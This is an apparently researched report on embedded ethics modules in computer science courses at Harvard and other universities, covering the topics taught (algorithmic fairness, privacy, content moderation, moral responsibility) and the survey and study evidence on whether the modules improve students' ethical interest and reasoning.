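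It might mean that the system is predicting the wrong thing. The impossibility theorem takes the predicted outcome as given, and COMPAS predicts arrest, which is not the same as crime. Another CS 181 module, which Diana Acosta-Navas taught from spring 2018 to spring 2020, was about this difference. Its assigned reading was a study of PredPol, software that predicts where crime will happen so that police can patrol there. As Acosta-Navas (2023) explains in *Machine Learning, Policing, and Discrimination*, researchers gave PredPol's algorithm the Oakland police's past drug arrests. The algorithm selected mainly low-income, mostly Black and Latino neighborhoods for patrols, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread evenly across the city. A score could meet all three of Kleinberg's conditions for arrests and still be unfair in this way.

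The class also voted on a parody early warning system for white-collar crime and discussed why the two systems might prompt different intuitions. Many students didn't get the joke. Acosta-Navas recommended explaining it more fully or using a realistic case, and cutting some of the philosophy to leave more time for discussion.

The next two versions used a realistic case in which students could make the mistake themselves. A healthcare algorithm was supposed to find the patients who most needed care, but it predicted the cost of their care instead. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients.

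In *Moral Responsibility in Development* (2023), the record of a module from spring 2022, Ellie Lasater-Guttmann divides the case into four stages. Students chose a way to approximate future healthcare need, decided what the company would do with the predictions, and described what success and failure would look like. They then learned that the real outcome was a failure and drew a causal chain from it back to the decisions that produced it. The assignment was to do the same for another harmful outcome, such as COMPAS's errors, and to write two alternative decisions for each morally relevant choice point. Lasater-Guttmann thought students enjoyed taking part in the case instead of observing it, but advised telling them more about why a company would use cost as a proxy for need.

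Michael Pope kept the healthcare case in spring 2023. Before students knew how it ended, they discussed in pairs which information would help direct resources to the neediest patients: insurance claims, electronic health records, or social factors such as housing and education. More information might improve the predictions but reduce patients' privacy. In the problem set that followed, a pharmaceutical company wanted a model for testing a drug against a devastating disease. Students compared possible models, including how uncertain their predictions were, and looked for ways that recruiting trial participants could distort the results. Pope writes in *Bias in Machine Learning Design* that students particularly liked the links between technical decisions and ethical outcomes. The healthcare discussion ran so long that it risked leaving no time for a second case, on PredPol, which he suggested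 dropping when time is short.

Over these five years, the module's question changed from what makes discrimination wrong to which design decision caused it. The later question suits a course in which students make such decisions every week, because they can act on the answer. But Pope's class agenda omits the theories and the theorem, which students still need. A designer who replaces cost with a good measure of need will still have two groups with different base rates and still have to decide which errors are worse.

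### Privacy and having nothing to hide

CS 1, Great Ideas in Computer Science, is for students with little or no background in the subject. Lyndal Grant taught its privacy module in spring 2020 and spring 2021. The module followed classes on simple encryption and covered why electronic privacy is valuable and whether the usual ways of protecting it work.

Students began with an invented app called COVID-TRACE PLUS. It installs itself on every smartphone, requires users to report their health daily, and logs who is nearby. When someone tests positive, it notifies everyone who came within 15 feet and gives them the time, the place and the infected person's full name. It also sends all its data to the health authorities. Groups of three or four listed their privacy concerns and then discussed whether, given the stakes, anyone should use such an app.

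The next topic was what Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum call the traditional paradigm of privacy protection, which combines informed consent with anonymization. COVID-TRACE PLUS has neither, so a student could object to it and conclude that an app with both would be fine. The rest of the class, as Grant describes it in *Electronic Privacy*, went against that conclusion:

- Terms of service are long and complicated, so agreeing to them may not amount to informed consent. The class looked at Amazon's terms for the Kindle.
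- Machine learning can infer sensitive facts from mundane data. A user who agreed to share the data may have had no idea what a company could work out from it.
- A few data points are often enough to identify someone in a supposedly anonymous dataset, as the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney has shown.

Some students will not care about this, because they believe that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear. That argument assumes that the only reason to want privacy is to conceal something discreditable. Grant challenged the assumption by distinguishing self-interest from the public interest. People may have other selfish reasons to avoid surveillance, or reasons that have little to do with themselves. The class's example of the fitness app Strava illustrates the second kind. Strava published a map of its users' exercise routes that revealed the locations of American military bases.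 A soldier who went for a run had nothing discreditable to hide, but the map put everyone on the base in danger.

For the assignment, students had to say whether New York City should pass a bill restricting the sale of phone users' location data, and give at least one reason based on the public interest. Their answers were thoughtful, but Grant suspected that they hadn't fully grasped how such reasons differ from those based on individual interests, which is understandable because many public goods also benefit the person arguing for them. In earlier versions of the module, only a few students spoke at first. Starting with small groups and a concrete case drew in more of them.

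A graduate module on big data, from spring 2019, drew a different distinction, between privacy as an interest and privacy as a right. In *Electronic Privacy and Big Data Systems*, Acosta-Navas describes a poll on whether it is permissible to analyze people's data without their consent in order to help them, as Facebook did to identify users at risk of suicide. Students who think of privacy as an interest are willing to weigh it against the benefit, while those who think of it as a right are less willing to let the benefit override it. The CS 1 question about COVID-TRACE PLUS, which includes the phrase "given the stakes", is worded so that students start by weighing privacy against the benefit. A student who believes in a right to privacy would have to challenge that wording.

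### Content moderation

The pilot's module for CS 134, Networks, dates from spring 2017. Explore AI Ethics lists David Gray Grant as the author of the course's module. Students had been learning how ideas spread through online networks, and the module addressed whether social media companies are morally obligated to suppress "fake news", and if so, which content and by what means.

The class covered the distinction between hard and soft censorship, which is roughly the difference between blocking content and making it harder to find. It also covered some of Mill's arguments against censorship in *On Liberty*. Mill held that a silenced opinion may be true, and that even a false one forces people to remember why they believe the truth. Finally, the class considered an argument that the fellow had reconstructed from a New York Times editorial, which held that fake news interferes with democratic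 government, so Facebook must suppress it. In a short essay, students identified a strategy for suppressing fake news and argued for or against the claim that Facebook was obligated to adopt it.

Tying the obligation to a particular strategy was a good idea, because a duty to put warnings on false stories is much easier to defend than a duty to delete them. Mill's arguments fit less well because they are about opinions, and someone who invents a news report to attract clicks isn't offering one. A student could accept everything Mill says about debate and still doubt that it protects fabricated reports.

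Meica Magnani and Susan Kennedy approached the subject through design in their fall 2020 module for CS50. They took their framework from the political theorists Joshua Cohen and Archon Fung, who set out five conditions for healthy public discussion in a democracy. CS50's *Guest Lecture*, the text of the module's lecture, explains them:

- Rights: citizens have basic liberties, including freedom of expression and association.
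- Expression: they have a fair opportunity to take part in public discussion, whatever their wealth or power.
- Access: they can get reliable information on public matters if they make the effort.
- Diversity: they have a good chance of hearing a wide range of views.
- Communicative power: they can explore ideas together with others and develop concerns that challenge the mainstream.

Students then compared two designs for Twitter. In the first, Twitter detects offensive language and nudges users to reconsider before they post. In the second, which a designer proposes as an alternative, Twitter publicly flags offensive posts and removes repeat offenders' tweets from the newsfeed, but leaves them visible on the offenders' own pages. The second design is a kind of soft censorship. It arguably respects the offenders' rights, since nobody deletes their words, but it reduces their opportunity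 for expression. But if abuse drives its targets off the platform, hiding it could increase the targets' opportunity for expression.

This is why opposing answers could earn credit under the grading rubric. The graded assignment had the same form and concerned Facebook, which could either put a warning on stories that fact-checkers dispute or prevent users from sharing them. Blocking the stories might improve access to reliable information but limit expression. Students said which design they thought was best and, separately, which best preserved the five conditions, so they could decide that democracy wasn't the only thing at stake. The framework doesn't rank its conditions, so students also had to decide which mattered most when they conflicted.

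The lecture gave them another design to test, from the philosopher Regina Rini. She thinks people treat a shared story both as an endorsement and as "just a retweet", so nobody takes responsibility for its truth. She proposes a colored dot beside each user's name that turns from green to yellow or red as the user shares more disputed news. Magnani and Kennedy suggest an alternative version of the module that concentrates on narrower problems, such as misinformation, and assigns Rini's essay.

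Lasater-Guttmann reached a similar conclusion after a fall 2021 module for CS 187, a course on computers and human language. Students read Mill and then considered whether a platform should use Grover, a program that recognizes machine-written text, to remove machine-written posts automatically. With a false positive rate of 2 percent, Grover would also delete about 6.2 million human-written posts a day in the United States. Students also had to say whether they would still use Grover if all those human-written posts came from a minority group, such as speakers of African-American Vernacular English. This is the same fairness problem as in CS 181, where the false positives were innocent defendants. The students' conclusions were good but so varied that whole-class discussions were hard to manage, and *Free Speech and Content Moderation Online* (Lasater-Guttmann 2023) recommends using only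 examples of misinformation.

### Topics in 2025

In 2021, CS 187 students discussed what a platform should do with machine-written text once somebody posts it. By 2025, they were discussing what companies owe the public when they create AI chatbots.

That year, in a course on planning and learning methods in AI, Pope also taught a module about a 2023 crash in San Francisco. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving car, which then dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over. The Harvard Gazette quotes Pope describing the case as "a cautionary tale and a challenge for improving design" when a collision is unavoidable. Students considered how to design and train a system for situations that nobody can predict. The healthcare algorithm failed because its designers chose the wrong thing to predict, though a better choice was available from the start. Pulling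 over after a collision, by contrast, is usually the right thing to do, so the students had to think about how a car could recognize when a sensible rule has become dangerous.

Some older topics are still taught. In 2025, Huzeyfe Demirtas asked students in Systems Security whether a company may hack a hacker to get its stolen data back, or booby-trap the data so that it destroys the thief's computer. David Gray Grant had written a module on hacking back for the same course by March 2020, and Miller Larsen documents another module on the topic in *The Ethics of Hacking Back* (2023).

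## Whether the modules work: surveys, studies and student criticism

A module could succeed by making students more interested in ethics, by making them better at reasoning about it, or by changing what they do at work. Behrends and his co-authors set out to teach skills, so the most direct test of the program is whether students reason better. Most of the available evidence, however, is about students' interest or their confidence in their own skill.

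### The pilot surveys

The program surveyed students after each class in the pilot, which covered 14 courses from spring 2017 to spring 2018. According to *Embedded EthiCS*, more than 80 percent of students in every course agreed that the session was interesting, and in five courses more than 90 percent did. In all but two courses, more than 80 percent wanted to learn more about ethics in later computer science courses. About a quarter of the students left comments. Most were enthusiastic, and the complaints were largely about particular classes.

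These are good results for a new program that asked professors to give up lecture time. But students can enjoy an argument about fake news without getting better at noticing other ethical problems. The surveys also had no comparison group, so they can't show how many students were already interested before the module.

Behrends and his co-authors wanted to measure the program's effect over years, as students finish their degrees and start careers, and to compare it with other approaches. They thought that surveys before and after a single course would not be useful, because each module is designed to be a small intervention. That makes sense if the effect of one module is too small to detect but the effects of many add up. It also means that finding no change after one module would not count as evidence against the program. Researchers at Northeastern and Toronto did run such surveys and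 found that scores changed.

### Northeastern: attitudes before and after

Kopec, who later became director of Harvard's program, led the Northeastern study in fall 2021. It covered seven sections of five courses, including artificial intelligence, web development and cybersecurity. The modules lasted at most two class periods. Kopec and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and surveyed students before and after the modules, without a control group. Of 416 students, 189 returned a usable pair of surveys. The researchers excluded students who answered too fast to have read the questions, missed every session or filled in the wrong survey.

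Students rated their agreement with four statements on a scale of 1 to 5. A fifth statement, about how sure they had been of their major before they enrolled, served as a check because no module could change the answer. The last column of the table gives each change in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' answers varied, calculated from the standard errors that Kopec and colleagues report.

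| Statement (shortened) | Before | After | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology design is value laden at multiple points | 3.87 | 4.21 | +0.38 |
| It is important to consider the moral implications of each design choice | 4.57 | 4.65 | +0.12 |
| Every design choice the law permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 | −0.18 |
| Designers need to engage with experts from a range of disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 | +0.09 |
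| Check: before enrolling, I was confident about majoring in computer science | 3.63 | 3.71 | +0.06 |

The first three changes were statistically significant and the fourth was not. Responses to the check also shifted, which suggests that students became slightly more inclined to agree with everything. When Kopec and colleagues allowed for this, only the first and third changes remained significant. The third is more convincing than its size suggests, because students moved toward disagreement despite this general shift toward agreement.

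Even so, the modules explicitly taught that values enter at every stage of design and that the law doesn't settle what is right. Students who agreed afterwards may have changed their minds or remembered what the teacher thought. Some statements also left little room for improvement. Before any module, 64 percent of students gave the strongest possible answer on considering moral implications.

After the modules, students also agreed that the module had made them better at noticing ethical implications (4.13 out of 5), had motivated them to address ethical concerns in their careers (4.03) and would help them find assistance with such concerns (3.88). To check whether students were just being agreeable, the researchers also asked whether the module had improved their programming, and the average was 2.58, below the midpoint. This rules out students who would agree with anything, but students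 could still have exaggerated how much ethics they learned out of politeness.

Kopec and colleagues also used their results to question two of Harvard's recommendations. Computer science professors had little involvement in some of their modules, and the program ran without postdocs or a philosophy doctoral program. They concluded that a program can succeed without following either recommendation. The study shows that attitudes can shift under those conditions, but it didn't compare modules with and without an involved professor, so Harvard's arrangement could still work better. Kopec and colleagues also said it was hard to know whether their results would apply to programs like Harvard's.

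### Toronto: a control group and a follow-up

In winter 2021, Diane Horton and her colleagues at Toronto added two modules on COVID-19 contact tracing to a second programming course. In the modules, students argued for the viewpoint of an assigned stakeholder, such as a health professional. The control group took a different second programming course without the modules. Both groups answered six questions about their interest in ethical issues and their confidence in dealing with them, for a maximum score of 42.

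Somerset's *Notes on 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses'* reports that scores rose from 28.1 to 32.4 among the 217 students who took the modules, and from 27.9 to 28.2 among the 624 in the control group. The difference is about 0.6 standard deviations, which is large for two classes and some short writing. Horton and her colleagues did not assign students at random, and the control group had more women and more students who were the first in their families to attend university. But the two groups started with nearly the same score, so those differences probably don't explain much of the gain.

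The second study, from 2023, followed students into later courses. According to the summary in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, scores fell between semesters and returned to their earlier level after a module in a later semester. Behrends and his co-authors were therefore right to distrust a survey taken at the end of one course, since some of what it records will fade. But they also expected the effects of modules to compound, and the later module seems only to have restored the earlier scores. Horton and her colleagues conclude in the abstract, which is in the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations*, that "a modest number of periodic exposures" may be enough. That would help a program with four postdocs. The scores don't refute the habit hypothesis, because a student's confidence could level off while her reasoning kept improving.

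In the third study, from 2024, Horton and her colleagues looked at the modules' effects outside the classroom: whether students learned more about ethics on their own, recognized ethical issues during work placements and found the modules helpful there. They say their results suggest a positive impact but call for further assessment. Horton was more confident in the University of Toronto's *U of T initiative encourages computer science students to incorporate ethics*, saying the team has evidence that students get better at spotting ethical problems on the job and that the modules help them deal with those problems.

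Tran and Fiesler (2024), in *It's Not Exactly Meant to Be Realistic*, summarize what appears to be the same study less favorably. Former students who had taken modules were more likely to report encountering ethical issues in their jobs, but fewer than half said the training had explicitly helped when they did. They may have reported more issues because they had become better at noticing ethical problems, or because the modules had taught them to call more things ethical issues. Distinguishing these explanations would require an independent description of the same workplaces.

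### Later studies of confidence

Farghally, Seyam and Ellis (2025), in *Embedded Ethics in CS*, surveyed students at Virginia Tech before and after a semester with ethics assignments in three courses. In the two data structures courses, students became more confident that they could reason about ethical issues and defend their positions. In the final-year software engineering course, only one of six ratings rose significantly. That course had just 38 respondents, and they had already taken a required stand-alone ethics course, so they may have had less to gain. The study had no control group.

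Only half the students in Virginia Tech's data structures courses wanted similar assignments in other classes, compared with more than 80 percent in most of Harvard's pilot courses. The Virginia Tech students had written three or four graded pieces before they were surveyed, whereas Harvard surveyed its students right after a class discussion. Some of the Harvard students' enthusiasm may have been for a break from problem sets.

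There is also evidence that people can be confident about ethical issues without judging them well. Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 464 computing students and professionals for *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*. Those who had completed a computing ethics course were more confident that they could handle ethical issues, but also somewhat more inclined to techno-solutionism, the belief that technology can solve any problem. One statement used to measure this belief was "Biases in datasets can always be corrected with the right techniques." Students who had worked through the healthcare algorithm in CS 181 ought to reject that statement.

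Padiyath and colleagues asked about dedicated courses, so their finding may not hold for modules, and they can't show that the courses caused either belief. They also found that more confident people were more likely to say they had acted on an ethical concern at work, which supports using confidence as a measure. But someone who acts confidently on the belief that more data will fix any bias may make things worse.

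### Choosing a job

*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, a 2026 study by Abdalla and colleagues, surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Respondents ranked ethical concerns last of six named considerations, with an average rank of 5.01, while pay came first at 2.31. The survey then compared each person's stated concerns with the companies they had applied to. Of those who had applied to a company involved in something that concerned them, 55 percent said this information made them less likely to apply there.

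Nearly all the respondents attended universities that required some ethics teaching, either in a separate course or in modules. The result is discouraging, but it doesn't show whether that teaching works, because the study had no comparison group. Without the teaching, the ranking might have been even lower. Many respondents were also desperate for work in a bad job market, which an ethics class can't do much to change. One respondent dismissed privacy concerns with "I don't have anything to hide", an argument rebutted in Lyndal Grant's CS 1 module.

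### Testing the reasoning itself

None of these studies tested whether students reason better. Kopec and colleagues wanted to test this but had no doctoral students to mark the work. They considered existing tests of moral judgment, but some required a lot of labor, all were built for slightly different purposes, and none, to their knowledge, had received careful philosophical criticism. Dougherty says it is also still an open question whether students who encounter ethics in a theory course reason ethically in the technical courses they take next.

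Harvard is better placed than Northeastern to test this, since it has philosophers on staff and its modules already produce short essays. The philosophers could mark essays from students who had taken previous modules and students who hadn't, without knowing which group each student was in. Grosz's recommender exercise would be an even simpler test of the first skill, identifying a problem. A professor could give it to students who have taken several modules and students who have taken none, without mentioning ethics in the instructions, and count how many in each group ask whether the company should collect the data.

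Controlled tests are feasible. *Ethics vs. Abstraction* (2024) describes a lab study that randomly assigned 85 students to learn a method of sorting data into clusters through either an ethical narrative or abstract numerical examples. The students took tests before and after on both spotting ethical issues and the technical material. Such a study measures students' abilities instead of their own estimates of them, but it can't show whether they still spot ethical issues a year later, when they are busy with something else.

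### One class from two sides

In spring 2023, Lattman attended Megan Entwistle's CS 51 module on moral responsibility, so Entwistle's repository entry and Lattman's article in The Harvard Crimson's magazine describe the same session.

As Entwistle explains in *Moral Responsibility and Social Networks*, the class built up a principle of responsibility in stages:

1. The first version was that people are responsible for a bad outcome only if they caused it. Students tested it on Alice, a shopkeeper who sells rat poison to Zebulon, who then kills his neighbor's dog with it. In a poll, most students held only Zebulon responsible. After discussion, more of them thought that Alice might be complicit, which the principle can't explain.
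2. The next case was Facebook, which let advertisers exclude people from seeing housing ads on the basis of race, gender or religion. The advertisers did the discriminating, but Facebook gave them the tool. So the class extended the principle to people who act in a way that would foreseeably lead others to cause harm.
3. Students then considered vaccine misinformation that Robert Kennedy Jr. posted on Facebook in 2021. Facebook hadn't written the posts, but it had left them up. The class extended the principle again, to cover allowing others to do something that would foreseeably lead to harm.
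4. Finally, the class asked what a programmer can reasonably foresee. The case was a hiring algorithm that Amazon developed, which favored white male applicants because of the data used to train it. Students discussed whether Amazon's employees should have anticipated this.

By the third stage, the argument depends almost entirely on the word "foreseeably". Whether Alice shares the blame depends on what she could have expected Zebulon to do with the poison, and the same goes for Facebook and its advertisers. A student who accepts the whole argument still needs to know how to tell what is foreseeable before she can apply it to her own code.

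Entwistle writes that the response was "overwhelmingly positive" and that students felt they had gained a set of concepts they could apply to their own experience. Lattman noticed how few of her classmates had come, and she left without any idea of how to foresee or prevent harm. She felt she didn't yet have the technical expertise to judge the question about Amazon. The assignment asked what a software engineer should do if she can reasonably foresee that a design choice will cause harm. Lattman "dashed off" an answer saying she would not make that choice, and thought any decent person would say the same.

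The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Most of the students who came had chosen to, so their enthusiasm is little evidence about the other three-quarters of the course. Entwistle herself recommends simplifying the discussion of blame for past harms to leave more time for foreseeability, where Lattman felt lost. Lattman remembered the first 20 minutes as a dissection of the word "responsible".

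The assignment may also have been part of the problem. The class had taught students how to decide who is responsible, but the essay was about what to do. Lattman wondered whether an engineer whose manager gives her a harmful order should refuse, picket or quit, and a theory of blame doesn't answer that. Still, the assignment was more demanding than Lattman's one-line summary of her answer suggests. Students had to give an example scenario, use at least one concept from the module, and then grade three classmates' essays against a rubric.

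### The students' objections

Lattman quotes four other students, two mainly critical and two mainly appreciative. Her article's claim that few students take the program seriously is based on a handful of conversations and one poorly attended class. Still, the objections are specific enough to check against the modules' content.

Naomi Bashkansky thought the lecturers underestimated students by asking questions most people can already answer. Alexander Pedersen called his first module "really good" and every later one "almost funny-bad". He remembered a flow chart from his machine learning module, but wished the module had covered how biased data affects a system's predictions. If the flow chart was the causal chain that CS 181 students drew for the healthcare algorithm in spring 2022, the module did cover almost exactly the subject he wanted, but failed to get it across.

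Vadhan replied that CS 120 students on the whole welcomed a break from "non-stop technical material", and that the module was closely tied to the course. His homework problem on modelling fairness supports the second point. But Pedersen complained partly that quality varied, and a good module in CS 120 doesn't help students who took a different course.

Bashkansky also doubted that a module would make anyone question their career. Simmons told Lattman that feedback had been "extremely positive" and that she expected repeated modules to have an impact. She wrote that measuring success would take time because the evidence would come from the work students do in industry. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects one class to change a student's life, but critics would have to wait for evidence that nobody yet knew how to collect, and positive feedback is not a substitute for it.

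Of the other two students, Amy Zhou said the sessions had made her "think about the world in different ways", though she also found philosophy hard to translate into programming decisions. Annabel Lowe, who was taking CS 51, liked seeing a real-world application in a department that is mostly theoretical. She thought the program was very important but could definitely be better.

### Whether predictable answers matter

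Bashkansky's objection is the most serious of these because it challenges the claim that modules teach reasoning. If students know the approved answer before the class starts, they can give it without reasoning. The Northeastern survey gives her some support, since most students there strongly agreed that moral implications matter before anyone had taught them that.

An obvious answer can still be useful in teaching. Almost everyone agrees that Facebook shouldn't have let advertisers exclude people by race, so the case is a good test of a principle. If a principle implies that Facebook did nothing wrong, the principle is flawed. Programmers test new code the same way, by running it on an input whose correct output they already know. The results of the poll about Alice also changed during the discussion, so at least one of Entwistle's questions did not have a predictable answer.

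This defense works only if students notice that they are testing the principle. Lattman reported the Facebook question with its answer, "yes", in parentheses, as if the verdict had been the point. Entwistle found that asking whether Facebook, its users or both were responsible was not always the best way to start, and suggested first asking how the harm came about and how someone might have prevented it.

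Tran and Fiesler heard the opposite complaint, that ethics teaching can be too open-ended, in focus groups with 29 students working on group projects at the University of Colorado Boulder. One student said that an instructor had made ethics so subjective that there was no right or wrong, and that leaving everything open "won't teach us anything". Many wanted clear rules and examples of past failures. Tran and Fiesler recommend combining explicit guidance with practice on ambiguous cases.

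The CS 51 essay could have offered both. Students can agree in a sentence that an engineer shouldn't build something she knows will do harm. They would have to reason about a feature that helped most users but had perhaps a one-in-ten chance of seriously hurting a few, especially if her manager had already heard the objection and still wanted it shipped on Friday.
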